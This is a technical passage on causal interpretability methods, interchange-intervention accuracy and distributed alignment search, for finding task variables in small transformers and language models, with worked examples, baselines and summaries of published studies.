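The first step is to discard inputs that the network gets wrong. If it answers a source incorrectly, it may have inferred the wrong task, in which case the predicted output is based on a value of T that the network never held. Mueller and colleagues drop every example where the model errs on the base or on any of the sources paired with it. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, also keep only solved inputs, so that failures at the task don't count as failures of the interpretation. In one of their experiments the network solved 99.7% of test inputs, so the filter removed almost none. With a weaker network it removes more, because the network has to solve both inputs in a pair. At 80% accuracy only about 64% of random pairs remain, and the conclusions apply only to the inputs in them.

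The network can produce some correct answers without a task variable, by copying them from the context. Todd and colleagues report that about 90% of queries can be answered by copying when a sequence contains 200 facts, and 45% when it contains 50, so they also tested the network on sequences in which neither the final product nor its reversed form had appeared before. In the two-task example, the query repeats one of the two demonstrations in 168 of the 588 inputs. Those inputs should also be excluded, because a network that copies on them will keep giving the base input's answer after a swap, even if it relies on a task variable everywhere else.

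Several algorithms, including copying, can give the right answer on the same sequence. In an example from Todd and colleagues, a sequence ends with the query dp. The network could copy p from an earlier dp = p, or it could use dc = c to determine that d is the identity, the element that leaves others unchanged. To tell such algorithms apart, they built five sets of sequences, each supplying the facts that one algorithm needs. For example, sequences in the set for the identity rule contain a fact that reveals the identity but no earlier copy of the query in either order. With 50 facts per sequence, the network scored at least 97% on four of the sets and 60% on the fifth, which requires combining facts by associativity.

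For a task swap, the base and source should differ in both task and query. Ideally, all four combinations of their tasks and queries give different answers, so that the output shows whether the swap transferred the task, the query, both or neither. In the two-task example, 18 of the 49 combinations of base and source query meet this condition. Each query except 1 appears three times as a base and three times as a source, so the restriction does not favor any of the others. Also removing copyable inputs leaves 32,400 ordered pairs.

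Mueller and colleagues apply the same principle to language models with a multiple-choice dataset. They hypothesize that the model first finds the position of the correct option and then retrieves the letter at that position. One base question lists gray, black, white and pink under A to D, and the answer is D. A source question moves pink to third place and relabels the options E, Z, F and L, which makes the answer F. Copying the position from the source into the base should produce C, the third letter in the base. Copying the finished answer should produce F, and a swap with no effect leaves D.

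Sometimes a coincidence can't be removed. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), a study of how language models retrieve associated items from a prompt, uses input pairs on which three candidate mechanisms predict three different outputs. But one of those predictions is the same as the source input's own answer, so an apparent success for that mechanism could also mean that the intervention copied a finished answer.

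Generating the predicted outputs by running the causal model in code is safer than working them out by hand. Pîslar and colleagues illustrate their procedure with the base 4 + 2 + 8 and the source 3 + 9 + 7, replacing the sum of the first two numbers. They give the source's partial sum as 11 and the predicted output as 19, but 3 + 9 is 12, so the prediction should be 20. This slip in an illustration gives no reason to doubt their dataset. In a real dataset, though, the same error would matter because 19 is the source's own correct answer, so an intervention that copied everything from the source would be scored as correct.

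Every ordered pair of tasks should contribute equally. Suppose an intervention only erases the task information, and the network defaults to task 1 without it. With query 1 excluded, every swap from a task 1 source into a task 2 base succeeds, and every swap in the other direction fails. A balanced set gives an IIA of 50%, but a set in which 90% of the sources show task 1 gives 90%. With three tasks and a balanced set, the same intervention scores only about 33%. Reporting IIA separately for each ordered pair shows the asymmetry. Li and colleagues also check individual inputs, counting two as interchangeable only if the intervention works in both directions.

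Pairs that share a task but differ in the query belong in a separate set, where the base's answer should not change. Mueller and colleagues include a comparable check in a dataset whose variables are a city's country, continent and language. Half of the base prompts ask for the attribute that the intervention replaces, so the answer should change, while the rest ask for a different attribute, so it should stay the same. Copying the whole activation vector scored between 45% and 53% on average across layers, roughly what a method that always changes the answer would score.

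Ambiguous contexts, such as one that contains only 1 → 3, also need their own set, because the rival models disagree about them and including them would make the main IIA harder to interpret. They serve as sources for bases whose task is clear. The third task, f3, provides a control because 1 → 3 fits tasks 1 and 2 but not task 3. After a swap into a base with query 4, the probability should go to 6, 5 or both. If much of it goes to 0, task 3's answer, the intervention has probably disrupted the network.

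### The do-nothing and copy-everything scores

Two simple calculations show how well a set of pairs guards against false successes. The first is the do-nothing score, which is the IIA of an intervention that has no effect on the network. If the network solves every input, this score depends only on the tasks and the pairs, so the experimenter can calculate it before training.

In the two-task example, half of all random pairs share a task. The causal model predicts no change for these pairs, so doing nothing is always right. In the other half, the tasks differ, and doing nothing is right only when the base query is 1, which happens one time in seven. Doing nothing therefore scores 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/7 = 4/7, or 57.1%, so an IIA of 60% on random pairs is barely better than no intervention. Using only pairs with different tasks lowers the do-nothing score to 1/7, or 14.3%, and also removing base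 query 1 lowers it to 0.

For K equally likely tasks and random pairs,

do-nothing score = 1/K + (1 − 1/K) × a

where a is the probability that two different tasks, picked at random, give the same answer to a random query. With the three lines above, a is still 1/7, and the score falls to 3/7, or 42.9%. Restricting the set to different-task pairs leaves only a.

The copy-everything score is the IIA of an intervention that moves the source's whole state into the base, so that the network gives the source's answer. That answer always uses the right task, but with the source's query instead of the base's. Because f1 and f2 are one-to-one, it matches the prediction only when the two queries are the same, so the score on different-task pairs is 1/7. Tasks that are not one-to-one separate the hypotheses much less well, because copying everything scores higher on them. For example, if the task were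 to report whether the query is even or odd, two random queries from 0 to 6 would give the same answer 25 times out of 49, and copying everything would score 51% on swaps to that task.

| Pairs in the two-task example | Do-nothing score | Copy-everything score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 57.1% | 14.3% |
| Different tasks | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Different tasks, base query never 1 | 0% | 14.3% |
| Different tasks and different queries, base query never 1 | 0% | 0% |

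The third row assumes that source queries still range over all seven values. Even with the pairs in the last row, an intervention that disrupted the network so that it output a random digit would match the prediction one time in seven.

Published datasets have similar floors, and some are high. In the equality task that Geiger and colleagues used to introduce DAS, the network receives two pairs of items and outputs true if both pairs match or neither does, and false otherwise. If each pair of items matches half the time, an intervention that changes nothing and one that copies everything both score 50% on random input pairs. Their alignment reached 100%, so the floor doesn't undermine that result, but it would make a score of 60% or 70% hard to interpret.

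Mueller and colleagues describe the same problem in two-digit addition, where replacing the carry from the ones column with the carry from a random source leaves the output unchanged half the time. They therefore draw half of their pairs at random and construct the rest so that the output must change. (The paper describes the constructed pairs as leaving the carry unchanged, but its example, 17 + 75 with 11 + 71, changes it from 1 to 0.) An intervention that does nothing would score about 50% on the random pairs and 0% on the constructed pairs, or about 25% overall. The do-nothing score can also serve as the zero point when rescaling an IIA.

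### Held-out sets

Researchers sometimes withhold inputs from a network's training to test what it has learned to do. When training each of 45 networks, Mohammadpour and Franke left out predictions of the cause after both effects for one of the three systems, and they rotated which system this applied to across the networks. The error on the withheld predictions was about ten times the overall average but far below that of a random baseline. Todd and colleagues found near-perfect accuracy on eight-element groups that were absent from training, which suggests that the network learned a general method.

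The second purpose is to test the alignment. A search such as DAS fits a subspace to the pairs it receives and may exploit their peculiarities. The experimenter should therefore test the subspace on pairs not used in the search, even if the network itself trained on all the inputs. Running the same search on an untrained network checks for a different problem, that the search itself created the alignment. Mueller and colleagues provide separate training, validation and test sets. For a task in which the model must complete a sentence with the right name, the private test set uses names and objects that do not appear in the public training or test data. It is harder to set pairs aside when the input space is very small. The logic task of Pîslar and colleagues has 64 possible inputs and therefore 4,096 ordered pairs, and they trained each alignment on that same number of examples.

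For a task variable, three kinds of held-out pairs are useful, and each can expose a different error.

The first set has new queries. The search might use base queries 0, 2, 3 and 4, leaving 5 and 6 for the test. If IIA is high on the old queries and low on the new ones, the subspace probably holds something tied to particular queries or answers, as the joint-code model would predict. A real task variable should work with any query the network can solve.

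Testing on new contexts helps show whether the subspace represents the task or only particular demonstrations of it. In the two-task example, each task has 42 ordered pairs of demonstrations. The 12 pairs that include the input 6 can be held out for testing, leaving 30 for the search. Holding out whole demonstrations is stricter than holding out random contexts, which would mostly recombine demonstrations already used in the search. Failure on the held-out pairs suggests that the subspace tracks specific tokens in the context, but with so few contexts it could also be ordinary overfitting. A larger modulus would help distinguish these explanations.

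The last set, new ordered pairs of tasks, is informative only if there are at least three tasks. The search could use swaps from task 1 to task 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 1, so that every task appears once as a base and once as a source. The test then uses the three reverse directions. If these fail, the subspace may have captured a conversion between two particular tasks. For example, applying 3y + 1 mod 7 to any answer y from task 1 gives task 2's answer to the same query. An intervention that exploited this rule could pass every swap from task 1 to task 2 without setting a task variable, but the rule gives the wrong answer for most queries when the swap goes from task 2 to task 1.

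## Finding the task variable inside the network

Even a small transformer has many sites where a task swap could be made. A practical search begins by swapping entire activation vectors at each layer and position, because this requires no training. The results narrow the search to a few sites. Distributed alignment search (DAS) then looks within each of these for a subspace that encodes the task but not the query.

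### Swapping whole vectors by layer and position

Suppose the two-task network has four layers, takes in each number of the sequence as one token, and represents each position by a vector of 64 numbers. The demonstrations 2 → 4 and 6 → 1 then fill the first four positions, and the query 4 fills the fifth. Each position has an input vector and one vector after each layer, so there are 25 vectors to swap.

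A vector at the first position cannot hold the task. In a transformer that predicts the next token, information moves only from earlier positions to later ones, so a vector there depends only on the number 2, which can begin a demonstration of either task. The second position is the earliest that could hold the task, because the vector there can combine the 2 with the 4.

The first position is still a useful control. Swapping it can change the output by altering a demonstration but cannot carry over the source's task, so a high IIA there would suggest a fault in the pairs or the code. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) studied a language model that had to judge a dollar amount. As a similar control, they also ran their search on the token just before the amount, where they expected to find nothing.

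The base above has the answer 6. Suppose the source has the demonstrations 3 → 2 and 0 → 0 and the query 5. If the experimenter replaces all four demonstration positions in the base with those from the source before the first layer, the network receives the sequence 3, 2, 0, 0, 4 and outputs 5, as the select-then-execute model predicts. But this intervention only changes the context, so any network that solves the task would pass, including one that computes slopes or uses a joint code. A perfect IIA at the input is therefore not evidence for a task variable.

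Swaps after the last layer have a different problem, because only the vector at the query's position still affects the answer. Swapping the vectors at the demonstration positions does nothing, and swapping the one at the query's position gives the source's answer, 1. That vector may still contain some task information, but all that remains is to turn it into an answer. The answer alone does not determine the task, since 6 is both f1(4) and f2(2).

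In between, the outputs show when the task reaches the query's position. In an idealized network where this happens in the second layer, the sweep would look like this:

| Swap made after | All four demonstration positions | Query position |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 5 | 0 |
| Layer 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Layer 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Layer 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Layer 4 | 6 | 1 |

An output of 0 is f1(5), so the swap transferred the query but not the task. Both columns change at the same layer because they describe the same experiment with the roles reversed. Swapping the vector at the query's position combines the source's query vector with the base's demonstration vectors, and swapping the demonstration vectors produces the same combination when base and source are exchanged. One of the two sweeps is therefore enough if the set contains every pair in both orders. In a trained network, the change may well spread over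 several layers, with intermediate scores.

The sweep shows where the search at the query's position should start, but not where it should end. Swapping the whole vector after layer 2, 3 or 4 gives 1, and would do so whether the vector still holds the task and the query separately or already holds the finished answer. DAS can distinguish these cases because it is designed to swap only the task.

Before running DAS, the experimenter can also narrow the site to one component. Each attention head and feed-forward network adds its output to the vector at a position, and an intervention can replace one of these outputs alone. This may separate the task from the query without further search, because a head that moves task information to the query's position outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the demonstrations, and the query affects only the weights.

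Mueller and colleagues compared whole components with subspaces in GPT-2 small. The model completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and four attention heads carry two signals, the position and the identity of the name that appears twice. The best assignment of whole heads used three for position and one for identity, with mean squared errors of 2.45 and 2.82 respectively in predicting the model's preference between the two names. Using DAS to find subspaces of the heads' outputs lowered these errors to 2.20 and 2.08.

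### When no single position carries the task

Sweeping one position at a time can miss a task variable. Both demonstrations in the base show task 1, and the network may store this at both the second and fourth positions. If the experimenter replaces only the fourth vector, the copy at the second position remains, and the output may stay at 6. That result would not show that the fourth position plays no part.

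In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) studied Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with 28 layers. Each prompt contained five demonstrations of one of eight tasks, such as capitalizing a word, repeating it or giving its antonym. From layer 4 onwards, a simple classifier could identify the task with 100% accuracy from the vector at the last demonstration token. But replacing that vector with its average over ten prompts for another task never made the model perform the other task, at any layer they tried. Replacing the vector at the first query token didn't work either. Setting the last demonstration token's vector to zero at layer 14 left the model's accuracy at 100%.

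Replacing many positions together did work for some tasks. At layer 8, they replaced the vectors at all the demonstrations' output tokens, about 19 in total, with those from capitalization prompts. The model then capitalized the query in 94% of 50 prompts whose task was to repeat a word. Replacing the demonstrations' input tokens as well raised this to 96%, but replacing only the input tokens gave 0%. Across three task pairs, replacing seven output tokens transferred the task about 1% of the time, ten tokens 10%, and all of them 90%.

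A single-position sweep that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence against a task variable. However, these experiments do not rule out that some single position would work. Cheng and Zhang's list of single positions omits the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The 96% is also close to the best case. Transfer averaged 16.7% over all 56 ordered pairs of tasks, and only seven pairs reached 50%.

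The successful swaps are hard to interpret too. Replacing every demonstration output at an early layer is close to replacing the context, and any network that solves the tasks would pass that test. The averaging also complicates the comparison between layers. Copying the demonstrations from one real prompt at layer 0 should have come close to changing the context, but transfer there was only 5%, probably because an average over ten prompts mixes different words. The peak at layer 8 might then partly reflect where averaged vectors work best. The swaps may not have transferred an abstract task, since nothing transferred between capitalizing a word and capitalizing it with a period at the end. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the demonstrations store a template for the output.

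Redundancy is easy to guard against in the two-task network because the four demonstration positions have only 15 non-empty subsets, and the experimenter can test them all at every layer. Contexts with a single demonstration also help, because they contain no second record of the task. A successful swap differs less from a change of context the more positions it needs and the closer it is to the input.

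### How distributed alignment search works

Suppose the sweep identifies the query's position after layer 2, where the vector h has d = 64 numbers. DAS searches for a k-dimensional subspace where replacing the base's component of h with the source's has the same effect as setting T.

A matrix R with k rows and d columns describes the subspace. Each row is a direction of length 1, and the rows are perpendicular to each other. Multiplying R by h gives k coordinates, which locate the vector within the subspace. Multiplying those coordinates by Rᵀ, the transpose of R, turns them back into a vector of d numbers. If h_b comes from the base and h_s from the source, the patched vector is

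h_new = h_b + Rᵀ(R h_s − R h_b)

The term in brackets is the difference between source and base within the subspace. Adding it to h_b replaces the base's coordinates in the subspace with the source's and leaves everything perpendicular to the subspace unchanged.

For example, let d = 2 and k = 1, with h_b = (3, 1), h_s = (1, 5), and R consisting of the single row (0.6, 0.8).

R h_b = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6

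R h_s = 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.6

h_new = (3, 1) + 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 2.6)

The patched vector has the source's coordinate along the chosen direction, since 0.6 × 4.2 + 0.8 × 2.6 = 4.6. Along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6), it keeps the base's coordinate of −1.8, while the source's is 2.2. If the first direction held the task and the second held the query, the patch would change only the task. Swapping a single neuron could not have produced this vector, because both of its numbers differ from the base's.

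The rows need length 1 for this to work. If the row were (1.2, 1.6), which has the same direction but twice the length, the formula would add (4.8, 6.4) instead of (1.2, 1.6) and far overshoot the source's coordinate.

The search starts from a random R. For each training pair, the experimenter runs the network on the base and the source, forms the patched vector, and finishes the base run with that vector in place. The loss is the cross-entropy between the network's output and the high-level model's correct answer for the swap. If that answer is 5, a probability of 0.1 for 5 gives a loss of 2.30, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. Gradient descent adjusts R to lower the loss while keeping its rows perpendicular and of length 1.

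This process changes only R. The network's weights stay frozen because training them on the same loss would create the variable the experimenter is looking for. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* deliberately trains the weights to create such a variable.

Individual rows of R have no meaning when k is larger than 1. Rotating them within their subspace gives a different matrix but the same patched vector for every pair, so the result of a search is the subspace.

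Geiger and colleagues, who introduced DAS, describe it with a full d × d rotation: rotate the vector, replace some of its coordinates, and rotate back. This is equivalent to using only the k rows of the rotation that correspond to the replaced coordinates. They point out that learning only those rows requires far fewer parameters. A two-dimensional subspace of a 512-dimensional vector takes 1,024 parameters, compared with about 262,000 for the full matrix. In the two-task network, a single direction takes 64 parameters, or 256 if the site joins the vectors at all four demonstration positions.

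For a small network, they trained on 640,000 pairs in batches of 6,400, for at most ten passes through the data, with a learning rate of 0.001. This took less than ten minutes on one graphics card. The starting point affects where the search ends up, so they ran each search from three random seeds and reported the best result.

Once training ends, the experimenter fixes R and measures IIA on the held-out pairs. Five sites, three values of k and three seeds give 45 runs. Choosing the best of them is a form of fitting, so the highest score tends to overstate that run's true IIA. The experimenter should therefore use one set of held-out pairs to choose the run and a separate set to compute the reported score.

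### The hierarchical-equality experiment

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on hierarchical equality, their equality task with two pairs of items. They trained a three-layer feed-forward network on 1.92 million examples, each consisting of four random vectors, until it made no errors on training or test data. They then tested three causal models of the network. The first computes whether the left pair is equal and whether the right pair is equal, then compares the results. The second has a variable only for whether the left pair is equal, and the third stores the identity of the first item. All three models solve the task perfectly.

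For comparison, they aligned variables with individual neurons in two ways. One was a brute-force search that tried groups of neighboring neurons and kept the best. The other converted the subspace DAS had found into the nearest assignment of whole neurons. The table gives the best IIA in each case; chance is 0.50.

| Causal model | DAS, layer 1 | DAS, layer 2 | DAS, layer 3 | Brute force, layer 1 | Nearest neurons, layer 1 |
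|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Left equality only | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of first item | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Someone who tested only neurons would have concluded that the network doesn't compute the two equalities. But the brute-force search covered only a small part of the possible groups, so another group might have done better. The DAS scores are from the pairs used in the search, though the paper also tracks accuracy on unseen pairs. The drop to chance at layer 3 is expected if only the answer remains near the output.

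Geiger and colleagues also tested whether the subspace for left equality encodes the identity of the first item. They kept the subspace fixed and ran DAS again inside it, but did not find that identity (IIA of 0.51), so the subspace seems to represent the relation itself and not the items. BERT gave the opposite result on a task where the relation between two words determines the answer. Intervening on one subspace transferred the relation perfectly, but intervening on only part of it transferred the identity of a single word with an IIA of up to 0.98, so the subspace stored the two words rather than their relation.

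The same could happen with a task variable. A subspace might hold the two numbers of a demonstration, and copying both would pass every task swap. Suppose the base has the single demonstration 2 → 4 and the source has 4 → 6, both from task 1. If some part of the subspace holds only the demonstration's output, copying that part changes the base's demonstration to 2 → 6, which belongs to task 2. With the base query 4, the output would change from 6 to 5, even though neither input shows task 2. If the subspace stored only the task, copying any part of it could not have this effect.

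### Choosing the size of the subspace

The number of tasks suggests a starting value for k. A task vector is the average activation at the site over many inputs for one task, minus the mean of these averages across all K tasks. The K task vectors sum to zero, so they span at most K − 1 dimensions. If the network stores the task by adding one of these vectors to the rest of the activation, k = 1 should be enough for two tasks and k = 2 for three.

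Representing a variable in a trained network may take more than one dimension, even when the variable has only two values. In the hierarchical-equality experiment, where each variable has two values, IIA at the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer rose from 0.88 with one dimension per variable to 0.97 with two and 1.00 with eight. A single value can correspond to many internal states. In *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, Geiger builds a network by hand in which four neurons compare the items in the left pair. All four are zero when the items are equal. When the items differ, one or two of the neurons are positive, and the difference between the items determines which ones and by how much. One direction is still enough in this network because the next layer uses only the sum of the four neurons, but later layers in a trained network may use several directions.

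DAS also splits the activation into perpendicular parts. If the directions that carry the task overlap with those that carry the query, changing one may also change the other, and k = K − 1 may give an imperfect score even though the network represents both task and query.

A very large k causes a different failure, because the swap moves the query along with the task. When k equals d, the patched vector is h_s and the output is the source's answer. The query stays intact only if it fits in the d − k dimensions that the swap leaves alone. If the seven queries in the two-task example take up six of the 64 dimensions, any k above 58 must move part of the query. A smaller subspace can also move part of it if the training pairs don't penalize this, and the extra directions make it easier for the search to overfit those pairs.

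A sensible approach is to try k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keep the smallest value after which held-out IIA stops improving. Repeating the swap with all seven source queries then tests whether that subspace also encodes the query.

Repeating the search for many sizes becomes expensive in larger networks. Wu and colleagues developed Boundless DAS, which learns the size together with the rotation. It uses a full rotation, so that the vector has d new coordinates, and gives each variable a stretch of these coordinates between two movable boundaries, a and c. During training, the swap is partial. Coordinate i of the new vector is a blend of source and base, in which the source has the weight

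m_i = σ((i − a)/β) × σ((c − i)/β)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The temperature β controls how sharp the boundaries are. With a = 2.5, c = 5.5 and β = 1, coordinate 4 has a weight of 0.67 and coordinate 2, outside the boundaries, still has 0.37. Because the weights change gradually, gradient descent can move the boundaries. Training slowly lowers β. At β = 0.1, the same two weights are almost exactly 1 and 0.007, so the swap is nearly all-or-nothing. For the final evaluation, the method rounds every weight to 0 or 1.

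In successful runs on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, each variable ended up with 5–10% of the dimensions. In unsuccessful runs, the boundaries shrank until no dimensions were left. Boundless DAS is less useful for a vector of 64 numbers, because trying several sizes separately takes little compute and shows how IIA depends on k.

### Swapping several variables at once

A causal model with more than one intermediate variable also makes predictions about joint swaps. DAS handles these by giving each variable its own matrix, with all rows perpendicular across matrices as well as within them. To take one variable from source s1 and another from source s2, the formula adds two corrections to the base:

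h_new = h_b + R₁ᵀ(R₁h_s1 − R₁h_b) + R₂ᵀ(R₂h_s2 − R₂h_b)

In the two-task example, R₁ could stand for the task and R₂ for the query as stored at the site. Say the base has task 1 and query 4, so its answer is 6. The first source has task 2 and query 6, with the answer 4, and the second has task 1 and query 0, with the answer 2. Taking the task from the first source and the query from the second should give f2(0) = 0. If only the task changes, the output is 5, and if only the query changes, it is 2. A network could pass each single swap and fail this combined swap, for example if the two subspaces interact in later layers.

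Geiger and colleagues trained with a mix of interventions, some replacing one variable with its value from a single source input and others replacing both variables with values from two source inputs. Geiger aligned four neurons in his hand-built network with the left equality and four with the right. All 2,048 test interventions, on either variable or on both, gave the predicted output.

### Comparison with other methods

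The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues compares DAS with other ways of choosing what to swap. The simplest is to swap the whole vector. The others use the same causal model to learn a mask, which specifies which features to swap. The features can be the vector's own neurons, its principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) or the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents activations with many features, few of them active at a time.

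The table gives IIA in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer's value in brackets. The first two columns are for Gemma-2 2B on multiple-choice questions, and the third is for Llama-3.1 8B on two-digit addition.

| What the swap replaces | Position of the correct option | Answer letter | Carry in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 77 (93) | 95 (97) | 54 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 63 (84) | 84 (99) | 47 (58) |
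| Selected principal components | 52 (81) | 57 (96) | 37 (56) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 51 (65) | 73 (90) | 38 (55) |
| Whole vector | 44 (77) | 61 (100) | 35 (45) |

The position of the correct option is the closest thing to a task variable, because later steps use it to find an answer. DAS leads the other methods most clearly on this variable. Swapping the whole vector transfers the answer letter perfectly at the best layer, because there is no need to isolate the answer in a vector that already contains it. The averages include layers where a variable may not be present, so the best-layer scores are a better measure of whether a method can find it.

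DAS doesn't always score highest. For the carry variable in Gemma-2 2B, DAS reached 35% at its best layer, while masks on principal components and on autoencoder features reached 44%. Mueller and colleagues consider all the Gemma-2 results for this variable to be at chance. They suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that no linear subspace captures.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that both methods submitted for locating causal variables extended distributed alignment search (DAS) by replacing its rotation with a nonlinear map. Such maps can find variables that linear DAS misses, but their flexibility also makes it easier for the search to create an alignment that the network does not have.

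## What interventions have shown in small transformers

Three studies of small transformers are directly relevant to the select-then-execute claim, though their main evidence comes from methods other than DAS. Gibson and colleagues swapped the output of an attention layer between sequences. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, researchers moved activations to chosen points between three task vectors. D'Angelo and colleagues built a selection circuit by hand and compared trained networks with it.

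### A task vector in a two-layer network

Gibson and colleagues' experiments use Markov chains that share ten states but have different transition probabilities. The two-layer networks use vectors of 64 numbers and read sequences of up to 256 states. They predict the next state at every position, with the current state as the query.

To trace the circuit, they took one connection between blocks at a time, replaced its signal with the average over a batch of sequences, and measured how far the predictions moved. In networks that had memorized their chains, the important connections form a pipeline. The first attention layer gives each position the state just before it. The first feed-forward block encodes this pair of neighbouring states as a vector, λ. The second attention layer attends broadly across the sequence and averages these vectors, and the second feed-forward block combines the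 average with the current state:

φₙ = (1/n) Σ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ), summed over i = 1 to n

p̂ₙ = ψ(sₙ, φₙ)

Here φₙ is the task vector after n transitions, sₙ is the current state, ψ is the decoder, and p̂ₙ is the predicted distribution over the next state.

The encoder λ has to be nonlinear. A linear encoder would map each pair to a vector u(s) + v(s′), and the average of these vectors depends only on how often each state occurs. For example, the sequences 0, 1, 0, 1, … and 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, … have different transitions but equal numbers of 0s and 1s, so a linear encoder would give both the same task vector. A nonlinear encoder that outputs 1 when a state repeats and 0 when it changes would average 0 on the first sequence and 1/2 on the second. A linear probe on the raw tokens of the two-task example fails for much the same reason.

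To test φ causally, Gibson and colleagues replaced it in a network trained on 128 chains. They ran the network on one batch of sequences and recorded the second attention layer's output at every position, then ran it on another batch with the recorded outputs in place of the layer's own. They compared the result of this task swap with ideal predictors that infer the chain from one sequence and take the current state from either the same sequence or the other one.

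| Chain inferred from | Current state taken from | What a match would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Base | The swap moved the task alone |
| Source | Source | The swap moved the task and the query |
| Base | Source | The swap moved the query alone |
| Base | Base | The swap had no effect |

The patched network made its predictions by applying the source's chain to the base's current state. One passage in the paper's appendix pairs the patches with the opposite predictors, but the appendix's definitions and the main text support this reading. Patching the output of the first attention layer gave a similar result in an earlier phase of memorization, in which networks identify the chain from how often each state occurs.

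A swap is easier to interpret in this network than in most. No later layer moves information between positions, so the network can't work out the task again from the base's context. The current state reaches the decoder separately, through the first feed-forward block, so replacing the whole attention output leaves the query in place, and there is no need to search for a subspace. The separation is not quite complete, because the average φ includes the latest pair, which contains the current state. That pair's weight is 1/n, or 10% after ten transitions and 0.4% after 250.

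The experiment supports the existence of a task variable that the decoder uses and that is nearly independent of the query. It does not show that the variable takes one value at a time. The ideal predictor in this comparison is a weighted mixture of the 128 chains, and on long sequences it makes almost the same predictions as a model that selects one chain. The comparison does not distinguish mixing from selection because it averages over all positions and includes no predictor that uses only the most likely chain from the start.

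The swap does not show that the model has separate solvers either, since one feed-forward block decodes φ for all 128 chains. That block might contain separate groups of units for different chains, but the circuit tracing could not reveal them because it tests connections between whole blocks.

Indirect evidence suggests that the decoder may store the transition probabilities of every chain. Gibson and colleagues built a reduced model with only the encoder, the averaging step and the decoder. Removing one hidden layer from the decoder cut the number of chains at which memorizing was still worthwhile by about a factor of ten, while adding a layer to the encoder hardly changed it. The decoder thus seems to be the bottleneck, as one would expect if it stores these probabilities.

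### What the task vector contains

A swap of φ could succeed even if φ did not identify a chain. Since φ is an average over pairs, it could record how often each transition occurred, and the decoder could use the frequencies for the current state. This would be a context-statistics model, and swapping φ would replace one context's statistics with another's.

Gibson and colleagues tested this possibility by training linear decoders to recover either the chain's identity or the transition frequencies from φ. A vector that encodes one of these also carries some information about the other, so they rescaled each decoder's loss:

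rescaled loss = (L_network − L_best) / (L_other − L_best)

L_network is the loss when the decoder reads the network's own task vectors. L_best is the loss with vectors optimized to carry the quantity being decoded, and L_other is the loss with vectors optimized to carry the other quantity. A value below 1 means that the network's vectors contain more information about the decoded quantity than vectors optimized for the other quantity do.

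For the transition frequencies, the rescaled loss was above 1 at every vector size and number of chains tested. For the chain's identity, it was below 1 when the number of chains was small enough for the vector size. They conclude that φ represents the probability of each chain given the sequence. A linear decoder could miss frequencies that the network stores in nonlinear form, but the network's behaviour also suggests that it doesn't rely on them. Memorizing networks predict poorly on sequences from new chains, whereas a network that relied on transition frequencies should predict those sequences well.

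### The same architecture without a task variable

When training includes many chains, the same architecture learns a different circuit, known as an induction head. The first attention layer again gives each position the state before it. The second attention layer attends only to positions just after an earlier occurrence of the current state and copies the states there. In the sequence 3, 7, 2, 3, 5, 3, 7, 9, 3, the current state is 3 and the states after the earlier 3s are 7, 5 and 7, so the circuit predicts 7 with probability 2/3 and 5 with probability 1/3.

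In this context-statistics model, the query enters before the averaging, and the second attention layer's output is already an answer for the current state. Swapping that output should therefore transfer the source's answer, while the same swap in a memorizing network transfers the source's chain. Gibson and colleagues identified the generalizing circuit by tracing connections and measuring attention patterns. In the second layer, attention is spread widely in memorizing networks and concentrated on the matching positions in generalizing ones.

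The circuit a network has depends on both training time and the number of chains. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains went on to memorize them. Networks trained on more chains learned the induction head first, but those with fewer than an estimated 7,000 chains would eventually return to memorizing if training continued. The network in the swap experiment was trained on 128 chains, which puts it in this middle range. An earlier checkpoint of it might have had no task vector to swap.

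The lower threshold seems to depend on how quickly the two circuits form relative to each other. When Gibson and colleagues gave the decoder the true chain during training, which speeds up memorization, the threshold rose about tenfold.

A network that averages over the whole sequence does not necessarily select a task, even without an induction head. Gibson and colleagues ruled out an induction head by forcing the second attention layer to attend uniformly, but networks could still learn to generalize when their vectors had about 100 dimensions, one for each possible transition between ten states. In the reduced model, which also has no induction head, the decoder read transition statistics directly from φ. A model with an averaged vector and a shared decoder can therefore use either memorized tasks or statistics from the context, and a successful swap alone does not show which it uses.

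### Selecting a lag with attention

In D'Angelo and colleagues' task, each state in a sequence depends on the state k steps earlier, and the network has to infer the lag k. Every sequence uses the same transition probabilities. A sequence with lag k consists of k interleaved Markov chains. With lag 2, for example, the odd positions form one chain and the even positions another.

Suppose there are two states, 0 and 1, each of which repeats with probability 0.9, and the possible lags are 1 and 2. In the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, every step at lag 1 is a change, with probability 0.1, and every step at lag 2 is a repetition, with probability 0.9, so lag 2 fits far better. The state two steps before the seventh position is 0, so the prediction for that position is 0 with probability 0.9. Lag 1 would have given 1 with the same probability.

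Their hand-built circuit has three attention layers and no feed-forward blocks. The first layer compares the candidate lags at each position i by computing

r(i, k) = P(sᵢ₋ₖ → sᵢ) / Σ P(sᵢ₋ₗ → sᵢ), summed over the candidate lags l

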